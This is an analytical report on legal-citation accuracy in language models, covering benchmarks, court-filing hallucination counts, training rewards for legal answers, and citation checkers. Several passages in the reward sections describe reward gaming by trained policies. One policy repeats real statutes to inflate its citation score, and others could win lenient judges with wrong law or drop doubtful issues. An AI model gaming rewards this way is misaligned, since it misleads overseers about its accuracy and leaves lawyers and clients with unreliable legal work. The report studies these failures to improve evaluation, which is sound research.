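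Manrique and colleagues collected 11,055 written answers. Language models rated how directly each answer addressed the question and, separately, how well its facts matched an expert's reference answer. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.08, so an answer's relevance was almost useless for predicting whether it was correct.

Averages for whole models show the same problem. Qwen2.5 72B scored highest on relevance, at 0.82, but only 0.34 on correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.76 on relevance and 0.45 on correctness.

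The correlation is low partly because nearly all the answers were relevant, so the relevance scores could do little to separate good answers from bad ones. The result shows that relevance can't stand in for correctness on legal questions. It doesn't measure how well a preference score would predict correctness, because relevance is only part of what people prefer.

The correctness scores don't translate directly into error rates either, because a score drops when an answer omits points from the reference or adds others, even true ones. No model scored above 0.451, but this doesn't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. In a sample of 323 answers, the legal expert considered 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer.

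Choi and colleagues compare expert approval with factual error more directly. Seven law faculty members, one for each subject, graded answers to 21 questions from the Japanese bar exam. A law graduate then checked the legal references separately. The table shows results when a model received only the question, and when it also received sample answers and the relevant statutes.

| Model | Material supplied | Average grade (of 100) | False legal references |
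|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Question only | 29.8 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) |
| o3 | Samples and statutes | 30.5 | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 16.2 | 12 of 103 (11.7%) |
| GPT-4o | Samples and statutes | 17.6 | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Question only | 22.3 | 21 of 144 (14.6%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Samples and statutes | 37.1 | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

Given only the question, o3 earned nearly twice GPT-4o's grade but made about 11 false references per answer, while GPT-4o averaged fewer than one. It made more false references partly because it cited far more law, which probably helped its grade too. Its references were also three times as likely to be false as GPT-4o's.

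Supplying the statutes removed nearly half of o3's false references, but its grade rose by less than a point. The experts seem to have given these errors little weight or missed many of them. Seven of their comments on o3's answers mentioned invented laws or precedents, although the graduate found 539 false references in its 63 answers. Comments were optional, so their number doesn't show how many errors the experts missed.

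Expert grades and accuracy can also improve together. Claude 3 Opus had both the highest grade and the lowest error rate when it received the statutes. All three models are old, and every average grade was poor, so the individual rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison still shows that a ranking by expert grade can differ sharply from a ranking by false references.

Comparing answers from several models does not replace checking them. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer would have had no way to know which one.

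### Errors that reach court

The number of court cases involving AI errors keeps growing. Charlotin's database listed 2,203 in October, when Demir noted that 1,264 of them were from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

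However, Charlotin's count of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, but the recent figures may still rise as older decisions come to light.

None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If use of AI doubled and the error rate fell by half, the number of bad filings would stay the same. The decline could also come from filers checking their work more carefully.

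The database also leaves out errors that nobody caught. Charlotin doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, although the database includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Misrepresented authorities are harder to detect than invented ones, so the database probably misses more of them.

Its cases aren't typical of legal work either, because most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Those people often can't afford a legal database, and they may use different models from those law firms use.

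People without legal training may get worse answers than lawyers do from the same model. Lou and Shin point out that legal benchmarks use questions that lawyers have already prepared, with the important facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. Someone without that training may omit a decisive fact or bury it in a long story. A model's benchmark score is therefore closer to the best result such a person can expect than to the average.

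Measuring an error rate requires checking all documents, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for scientific papers by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

The invented references from 2025 equal about 0.13% of all the references in the audit. Since the audit also covers earlier years, the rate for 2025 alone must be higher. Models' own drafts could contain far more invented references, because the audit covers papers that authors chose to release, many of them written without AI. Invented references were especially common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the invented references.

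## Can a training reward check the law directly?

A program that looks up references in finished papers can also do so during training and reward the policy based on the result. Part or all of the reward then depends on sources instead of annotators' preferences. Such rewards have improved models' citations in Thai and Chinese law. But each covers only some of the kinds of error a legal text can contain, so a policy can earn the maximum reward while still making other kinds.

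### Three rewards for one Thai answer

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, trained small models to answer legal questions from supplied provisions. A search tool retrieves ten provisions for each question. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then a list of identifiers for the provisions it relies on. A program awards points in three steps:

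1. The output earns 1 point if it has the required structure.
2. If it passes that step, it earns 0.5 points for citing only provisions that the prompt supplied.
3. If it passes both, it earns up to 1 point for how well its list matches the correct provisions.

The last step uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited provisions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct provisions that the answer cites):

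F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper's sample output explains how a company director resigns and cites provisions 2 and 5. Suppose the prompt supplied both, but only provision 2 is correct. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67 and the total reward is 2.17 out of 2.5. Other lists of citations would earn the following rewards.

| Provisions cited | Structure | Only supplied provisions | F1 | Total |
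|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 and one that the prompt did not supply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An answer that cites a real but irrelevant provision scores higher than one that cites a correct provision alongside an invented one. That ranking may be sensible for a court filing. More seriously, the program compares only identifiers and ignores what the answer says about the provisions. An answer could cite provision 2, misstate when a resignation takes effect, and still earn all 2.5 points.

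The researchers therefore added a reward for the answer's content and tried two versions. One measures how close the answer's meaning is to a reference answer's, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The other has a 72-billion-parameter language model judge whether the answer covers the reference and whether it contradicts it. Training cost about $85 with the embedding model and $216 with the judge.

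### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

As in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), favours answers that score above their group's average. Here, each group consists of ten answers to the same question. The table gives citation F1 for two of the three models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Typhoon2 is a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on Thai text.

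| Model | Training | Commercial law | Tax rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon2 | None | 0.360 | 0.127 |
| Typhoon2 | Imitating example answers | 0.574 | 0.107 |
| Typhoon2 | Citation and similarity rewards | 0.683 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 0.410 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 | Imitating example answers | 0.569 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5 | Citation and similarity rewards | 0.715 | 0.156 |

On the commercial questions, which resemble the training data, the rewards worked clearly better than imitation. The tax questions come from real rulings that rely on 2.6 provisions on average, while the commercial questions need only one. On the tax questions, the rewards helped Typhoon2 and the third model, both of which had extra training on Thai, but made Qwen2.5 worse than it was before training.

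Search also limits the score, because a model can't correctly cite a provision that the search didn't return. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues put the highest possible F1 at 0.922 for commercial law and 0.481 for tax. GPT-4o scored 0.438 on tax without any of this training, which is close to the limit, while the small models scored below about half of it.

Training the third model, OpenThaiGPT1.5, on the citation rewards alone improved its citations but not its answers. Its F1 on commercial law rose from 0.430 to 0.670, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference and contradicted it slightly more often than before training.

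### Rewarding the right outcome

Other systems reward the final answer, usually to an exam question or a past case whose outcome is known. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, trained Qwen models on Chinese law with this reward:

reward = format + correctness × σ(T × ΔQ)

ΔQ is how much the model's written reasoning raises its confidence in its answer, σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and T is 0.2. A correct answer earns half the correctness points if the reasoning leaves confidence unchanged and 73% if ΔQ is 5. A wrong answer earns no correctness points, however confident the model is.

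The 14-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 64.2 to 72.2 on five tasks, which included predicting charges and sentences. On a separate set of legal questions it rose only from 81.0 to 82.9. The confidence factor accounted for about 3 points of the gain on the main tasks. Dai and colleagues treat higher confidence as a sign of better reasoning, but they did not test whether it matched how often the model was right.

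Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, added a small reward for the reasoning itself:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

The reward scores accuracy and format as 0 or 1. A language model scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2 by comparing the reasoning with the expected solution. A correct choice reached through invalid reasoning earns 1.0 out of 1.2, while a wrong choice earns at most 0.3. On three Chinese benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after imitation training and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. The average reached 53.2% when other models helped to revise the answers.

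These rewards check whether the model reaches the expected result, which a guess does a quarter of the time on a four-option multiple-choice question. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on multiple-choice questions and did not evaluate the reasoning steps. Neither paper measured whether the citations in a drafted document exist or support the text, so the gains are weak evidence of how either model would handle the Mata request.

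### Repeating a real statute

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for citing real statutes. Their program checks each cited statute against a database and counts the citation as authentic if the name and number are right and the quoted words appear in the official text. The reward is the share of all citations in the reasoning that are authentic. The check covers existence, matching references and exact quotation, three of the six requirements for a citation.

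In one experiment, the researchers added this reward to their usual rewards for correct outcomes. They kept it on throughout one training run and switched it off in another once it stopped helping.

| | Before | Reward always on | Reward switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic share of citations | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
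| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

With the reward always on, the policy learned to cite the same real statutes repeatedly. This lowered the share of false citations without making the legal content more accurate. The averages imply roughly 1.5 false citations per answer before training and 0.8 after. If the number had stayed at 1.5, repetition alone would still have raised the share of authentic citations to about 88%.

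Counting each statute once would stop the repetition, but the policy could then pad its answers with different real statutes that are irrelevant to the case. Hu and colleagues instead monitor performance on a separate set of cases. When a side reward stops improving that performance, they switch the reward off and return to the best earlier version of the policy.

Another of their side rewards addresses relevance by having Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the cited statutes support the conclusion, which is closer to what a court needs to know. But this reward depends on a language model's reading of the law, and a policy could earn it by arguing persuasively from the wrong statute.

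On a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, the full system raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 0.641 to 0.779, above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.747. But imitation training had already brought the model to 0.767, so the rewards contributed only about a tenth of the gain.

A more ambitious proposal would have the policy translate law into formal rules that a computer can execute. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a verifier supplies the reward, using tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. Such tests could check how a rule applies to stated facts, which a citation lookup can't do. But a translation could pass every test and still be wrong about a situation that no commentator had considered. The reward also would not establish whether the facts a client provides are true.

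### Checking one claim at a time

Researchers outside law have developed rewards for text that has no single correct answer. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Lin and colleagues (*FLAME*, 2024) used automatic fact-checks to decide which of two answers a model should prefer, then trained the model on those preferences with DPO. The fact-check splits an answer into claims and checks whether retrieved text supports each one. This replaces the judgment of an annotator, who might get it wrong, but the model still learns from a fixed set of pairs.

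Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, brought the fact-check into reinforcement learning, so it scores new answers as the policy changes. This required a faster check, and they cut the time from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that the retrieved text supports, and W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this kind of reward as a baseline, explains that the terms for detail and relevance prevent degenerate solutions such as overly short answers.

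A detailed answer can still drift off the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A model trained to write legal text could similarly fill a brief with undisputed rules while leaving out the disputed one.

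The table shows average scores across six general benchmarks for versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained with different rewards. The last column shows how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
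| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most accurate version was the least helpful, because it added true statements that did not address the question. Adding the preference term restored helpfulness but lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points compared with rewarding support alone. That version still made almost 11 unsupported claims per answer. The researchers used different models for training and evaluation, but no people checked the results.

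A legal claim may be false even if a retrieved page supports it. For example, a 2015 article would support the claim that courts defer to agencies under *Chevron*, but that claim is now false. The fact-check needs current law from the right court, which a general web search doesn't guarantee.

Developers can avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a factual checklist prepared in advance and a separate reward model for truthfulness. Training then takes fewer resources, but it again relies on a learned score, and the reward model that produces it cannot look up a case missing from the checklist.

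### Rewards that favour abstention

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward. An answer earns 1 point if a language model finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also earns 1 point, so a guess can never earn more than abstaining.

The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy from abstaining every time, which this reward otherwise seems to encourage. Suppose the original model answers a training question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. With the weak penalty used here, the ideal policy would almost never answer wrongly and would keep the original ratio of correct answers to abstentions, so it would answer correctly about 75% of the time and abstain about 25%. On new questions, the policy has to predict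 for itself when it is likely to be wrong.

Qwen3-8B gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In longer answers, the rate of false claims fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained on a claim-by-claim score. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any general skill dropped by more than 10%, which partly explains the small losses.

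The check has a serious weakness for legal citations because it tests for contradictions but does not require support. The documents come from a collection assembled before training. If the policy invents the case *Varghese*, that collection probably contains nothing about it, so nothing contradicts the answer and it receives the full reward. A legal version would need to treat a case missing from a complete database as an error.

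An all-or-nothing reward also becomes less useful as documents get longer. If each citation is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 36% of drafts with 20 citations would earn the reward. With 100 checkable statements at the same accuracy, 0.6% would, and most groups of drafts would contain no fully correct draft for the model to learn from. A developer could score a brief one paragraph at a time, but would then miss contradictions between paragraphs.

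### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric becomes a reward when a model applies the rubric's criteria to each draft and adds up the points. Whether that reward measures legal accuracy depends on what the criteria require. The criterion "Discusses whether the accident had an external cause" rewards coverage, because a draft can meet it even if the discussion is wrong. The criterion "Concludes that the accident had no external cause" rewards a particular legal conclusion.

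Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, score whether a draft mentions the legal issues separately from whether it reaches the court's conclusions on them. They used a language model to turn about 24,000 Korean court judgments into rubrics that list the issues in each case and the court's conclusion on each issue. A draft can earn up to 10 points: 5 for predicting the court's order, 2 for mentioning the issues, and 3 for matching the court's conclusions on them.

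With four issues, a draft earns 0.5 points for each issue it mentions and another 0.75 for each it gets right. A draft that mentions all four but gets everything wrong earns 2 points, while one that correctly predicts the order and discusses none of the issues earns 5, even if the prediction was a guess.

Two groups of lawyers applied these rubrics consistently, with an agreement of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rubrics in JudgmentBench, by contrast, did little to separate better memos from worse ones. On the first set of rubrics, the lawyers agreed less with the stronger model judges, at 0.62 to 0.74. An analysis of Gemini 2.0 Flash found that it graded too generously because it accepted similar but incorrect legal concepts in place of the right one. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to make the same substitutions.

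Lee and colleagues then used the rubric score to train Gemma-3-4B. The trained model predicted orders better and reached more correct conclusions on individual issues, but it mentioned fewer of the issues. The drop in issues mentioned is surprising because the rubric never deducts points for raising an issue and getting it wrong. They suggest that a mistake on a smaller issue often leads to a mistake on the order, which carries half the points, so the model learned to leave out doubtful issues. Giving the model retrieved law, instead of training it, improved all three parts of the score.

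This reward doesn't check citations. In their data, the researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers for a single rule about fraudulent transfers, while any one judgment cites only one or two. A reward that matched a draft's citations to the judgment's would therefore mark many good authorities as wrong. An F1 reward for a US brief would have the same problem, since several cases can support the same point equally well.

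### Adding a preference score

No check covers everything a lawyer wants from a draft, so developers usually combine several rewards, but simply adding them can work badly. When Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 with both of their content rewards, its combined score for citations and content was lower than with either one alone. Hu and colleagues found that using all their side rewards throughout training did no better than rewarding correct outcomes alone.

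When the sum includes a preference score, the weight on that score determines how many unsupported claims a draft can contain and still outscore a fully supported one. Under the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, with μ = 0.1 and no term for detail, a fully supported draft of 20 claims that loses to the reference answer scores 20/21 = 0.952. A draft of the same length with two unsupported claims that beats the reference answer scores 18/21 + 0.1 = 0.957, so training would favour it. Lowering μ to 0.05 would reverse the order, but a winning draft with one unsupported claim would still score slightly higher than the fully supported one.

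Under GRPO, a small weight can also matter more than it appears to. The usual version subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four drafts under the *Unilaw-R1* reward all choose the right option in the right format, and their legal validity scores are 2, 2, 1 and 0. Their rewards are almost equal, at 1.2, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, but GRPO converts them to about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. If the drafts had differed only in accuracy, with two right and two wrong, the values would have been 1 and −1. So once every draft passes the heavily weighted accuracy check, the lightly weighted legal validity score can affect training about as much as accuracy would have.

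A developer can instead make passing the checks a condition of the reward, as the Thai study does with its citation steps. A draft would earn its preference score only if every citation exists, so good prose could not make up for an invented case. But the preference score would still rank the drafts that pass, including on matters the check doesn't cover. A polished paragraph that cites *Rimstat* for a rule about bankruptcy stays would pass, and could still score higher than a plainer one that gets the law right.

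## Can a separate checker certify a finished draft?

A developer can keep a checker out of training and run it only on finished drafts. The policy then can't learn which errors the checker misses, and the checker can spend minutes on a paragraph instead of the few seconds that training allows. It can also help a lawyer more than a score does by pointing to the passage that looks wrong and the source that contradicts it. But it can certify the draft only if its rate of missed errors is known and holds for new documents.

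### From invented cases to misstated holdings

LePhantomCite, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built around their five types of citation error, contains 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into half of these, for example by changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". The remaining 300 texts are descriptions of real cases' rulings, written by older language models.

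The researchers gave several models tools to search the web, read decisions and look up citations in the free database CourtListener. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The table shows the share of errors that the two best systems found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
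| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Without the tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers made sure the citations were false by using series of reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The false citation for *Varghese* uses a real series and would be harder to rule out. Judging by the percentages, the test set also had only about 31 of these citations, so GPT-5 could still miss several per cent in a larger test. The results on mismatched names are better evidence, because both the name and the reference were real.

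The result on misstated holdings may also overstate the checkers' accuracy. Of the benchmark's 416 misstatements, 258 come from the older models' 300 statements. A checker could reject all 300 without reading any cases and be right 86% of the time. Misstatements in a good brief are likely to be subtler.

Wrong page citations are hard to catch, partly because many free copies of decisions lack the official page breaks, which commercial publishers added. About a fifth of the decisions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

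Some of GPT-5's misses have simpler causes. More than a third occurred because it reached its 30-step limit, and nearly another third because it stopped early, overlooked a passage or gave its answer in the wrong format. A higher limit would probably help, but real documents also take far more work to check. The excerpts typically contain two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

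### How many of the flags are right?

These are percentages of passages, not of citations or documents. One citation can give a checker three passages to examine: the reference, the quotation and the statement of the holding. A flag counts as correct if it overlaps with a passage that contains an error.

Liu and colleagues summarise GPT-5's performance as 84.4% recall and an F1 score of 55.0%. As in the Thai citation reward, F1 combines recall with precision, which here is the share of flags that are right. The two figures are enough to recover the precision:

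precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

Over the 390 excerpts in the test set, GPT-5 found about 265 errors and wrongly flagged about 385 passages, so about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code found fewer errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. In LePhantomCite, 1,107 of 4,499 citations are wrong, or about a quarter, because the researchers wanted a balanced test. Most real briefs should have a lower rate. If a checker's recall and its false flags per sound citation stay the same, the odds that a flag is right are

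(recall / false flags per sound citation) × (wrong citations / sound citations)

The benchmark's figures imply that GPT-5 raises about 0.40 false flags per sound citation and Claude Code about 0.064. The first ratio is therefore about 2.1 for GPT-5 and 9.8 for Claude Code.

| Share of citations that are wrong | GPT-5's flags that are right | Claude Code's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
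| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In briefs with 20 citations, of which one is wrong on average, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about eight passages per brief, and Claude Code about one. If errors are independent, GPT-5 would miss at least one wrong citation in about a seventh of the briefs, and Claude Code in nearly a third. A lawyer could sensibly use either checker to decide what to read first, but not to certify that the brief's citations are accurate.

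The checkers did find errors that nobody had planted. The original briefs contained more than ten mistakes by their human authors, such as citing volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* for a case in volume 276. The lawyers and their opponents had apparently missed them.

### When none of the options is right

A checker also has to recognise when no available authority supports a statement. Demir's test removed the correct holding from some questions, and general language models often failed to recognise that it was missing. The study also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026.

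TypeSafe trains Jev on outcomes instead of preferences. The label for each question is the answer that proved true, and the reward depends on the probability the model gave that answer. The company hasn't published its exact method, but Demir notes that an open version uses strictly proper scoring rules, which give a model the best expected score when it reports its true probabilities.

A simple example is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the holding is right and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that holdings of a certain kind are right 70% of the time. A model that states a probability p has an average penalty of

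0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected Brier penalty is 0.30 if its stated confidence is 100%, 0.25 if it is 50%, and 0.21, the minimum, if it is 70%. Preference training does not penalize false confidence in this way.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
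| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev was the most cautious, but it rejected the correct holding in about a quarter of the questions that had one. Gemini arguably did better overall. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider to abstain wrongly at the same rate as Gemini, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the questions with no correct holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

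With a decision model, a firm can make such adjustments by changing how high the probability of "none of these" must be before the model abstains. Asking an ordinary model how confident it is works less well. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna stated an average confidence of 91% in the holdings it chose when none of the options was right.

Decision models are also cheap enough to check every citation. At about one cent per 1,000 questions, pplx-decider costs about a fiftieth as much as Gemini. Demir therefore tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions that had a correct holding and would need a lawyer's review rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

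The two models made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, both would have chosen a wrong holding on fewer than 5% of the questions, and not always the same wrong holding. Checking with a second model therefore helps much less than getting a second independent opinion.

Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary review. Per hundred questions, Gemini alone produces 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews, while the pair produces 9.4 and 12.7. The pair is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and a false citation in a brief surely harms a lawyer more than one extra lookup. When a wrong citation was counted as 10 times as bad, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced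 wrong citations to about 2% or less.

Even 2% is high for a document with many citations, although these questions were deliberately difficult. They also test only one way authority can be missing. The wrong holding always came from another real case, so the results don't show whether decision models can recognise an invented case, an overruled one or one from the wrong jurisdiction.

### The same text, a different verdict

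A checker that looks up citations can only be as reliable as the collection it searches. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026), four language models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program counted each statute they cited as fabricated if it was missing from a database of citations taken from Ukrainian court decisions.

Ovcharov ran this check twice on the same answers, using versions of the database built about ten weeks apart. The first version drew on roughly 33,000 decisions, and the apparent fabrication rate was 15% to 21%, depending on the model. The second drew on 58 million decisions, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

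Nearly all the apparent fabrications were therefore real articles missing from the first database. One answer about customs violations cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover that subject, and the program rejected all six. For a fifth system, which searched court decisions before answering, the check against the first database flagged 54 different articles, all of which were real.

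Rarely cited provisions are the most likely to be missing. If a database contains a random fraction p of all citations, the chance that it includes a provision that courts have cited m times is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A database containing a random sample of one in 700 citations would have a 76% chance of including a provision cited 1,000 times, but only a 13% chance of including one cited 100 times. A checker that rejects provisions missing from the database is therefore more likely to wrongly reject rarely cited ones, which a lawyer with an unusual case may need.

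The larger database flagged only four articles in the four models' answers. Two were certainly invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov couldn't classify the fourth, article 261 of the Labour Code, which may have been repealed. A lookup gives the same result for an invented article, a repealed one and a real one missing from the database, but a lawyer would need to respond differently to each.

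A routine update overwrote the first database, so nobody can repeat the original check. A certificate would therefore need to state which version of a database the checker searched, and someone would have to keep a copy of that version.

US case law has similar gaps. A CourtListener lookup couldn't find 132 genuine citations in LePhantomCite's test set, often because they used numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. The better systems looked for other evidence, such as a later court filing that quoted the same citation. But Claude Code sometimes confirmed only that the case existed, without checking the Westlaw number.

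Commercial databases would fill many of these gaps, but Liu and colleagues report charges of up to $100 per query. In Canada, by contrast, the free database CanLII covers courts throughout the country, and its collection is generally complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Finding a case also doesn't establish that it is still good law. CourtListener doesn't record whether later courts have overruled a decision, so a lookup there wouldn't reveal that a brief relies on an overruled case such as *Chevron*.

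Two checkers can give different verdicts on whether the same source supports a claim. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The checkers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of citations as unsupported. On claim-source pairs labelled by people, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o rejected 92% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 46% of the supported ones. Most of the difference in the share flagged came from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

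### A guaranteed error rate

If checkers are inconsistent, a developer can measure one checker's mistakes on labelled examples and use them to set its threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. Its method splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those that score below the threshold.

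The Mata paragraph might contain three claims: the Montreal Convention sets a two-year limit, bankruptcy halts claims against the bankrupt company, and *Varghese* held that the halt suspends the limit. If a checker scored them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.70 would remove the last claim, which is false, and keep the two true ones.

To choose the threshold, a developer needs n drafts in which experts have labelled every claim. For each draft, the developer records the highest score that any false claim received. This is the level the threshold must exceed to remove every false claim in that draft. The developer sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at number k, where

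k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the error rate that the developer will accept. Only claims that score above the threshold stay in. With 99 labelled drafts and α = 10%, k is 90.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new draft is of the same kind as the 99 labelled ones, so that any order of the 100 drafts was equally likely. If each draft is ranked by the highest score among its false claims, the new draft is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 positions, its highest score for a false claim is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

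This guarantee comes much closer to certification than a preference score does. It applies to a single draft, has a stated error rate, and holds however poor the checker's scores are, although a poor checker has to delete more claims. With n labelled drafts, the error rate α can't be less than 1/(n + 1), so stricter targets need more drafts. A 1% error rate takes at least 99 drafts and a 0.1% rate at least 999, and lawyers would have to check them all claim by claim.

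Under the guarantee, a claim counts as correct if the labeller would accept it. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the labels can come from experts, crowd workers or an automatic fact-checker. If the people labelling the drafts accept *Varghese* as a real case, the method guarantees only that they would probably accept the claims that remain in the draft.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly 30% to 80%. For mathematics, the share rose from 75% to 95%.

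An answer whose claims have all been removed counts as correct, and such answers are common at strict targets. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied a 95% target to systems that search for evidence before answering. On three sets of general questions, only 17% to 60% of the answers had any claims left.

The lowest figure came from GPT-6 Luna on questions that people had typed into Google. The method easily met its target, with about 98% of all answers free of unsupported claims, but 83% of the answers were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 89% were fully supported, which is better than the 65% before filtering but below the advertised 95%. The 89% is the relevant figure for a lawyer, who reads only the non-empty answers.

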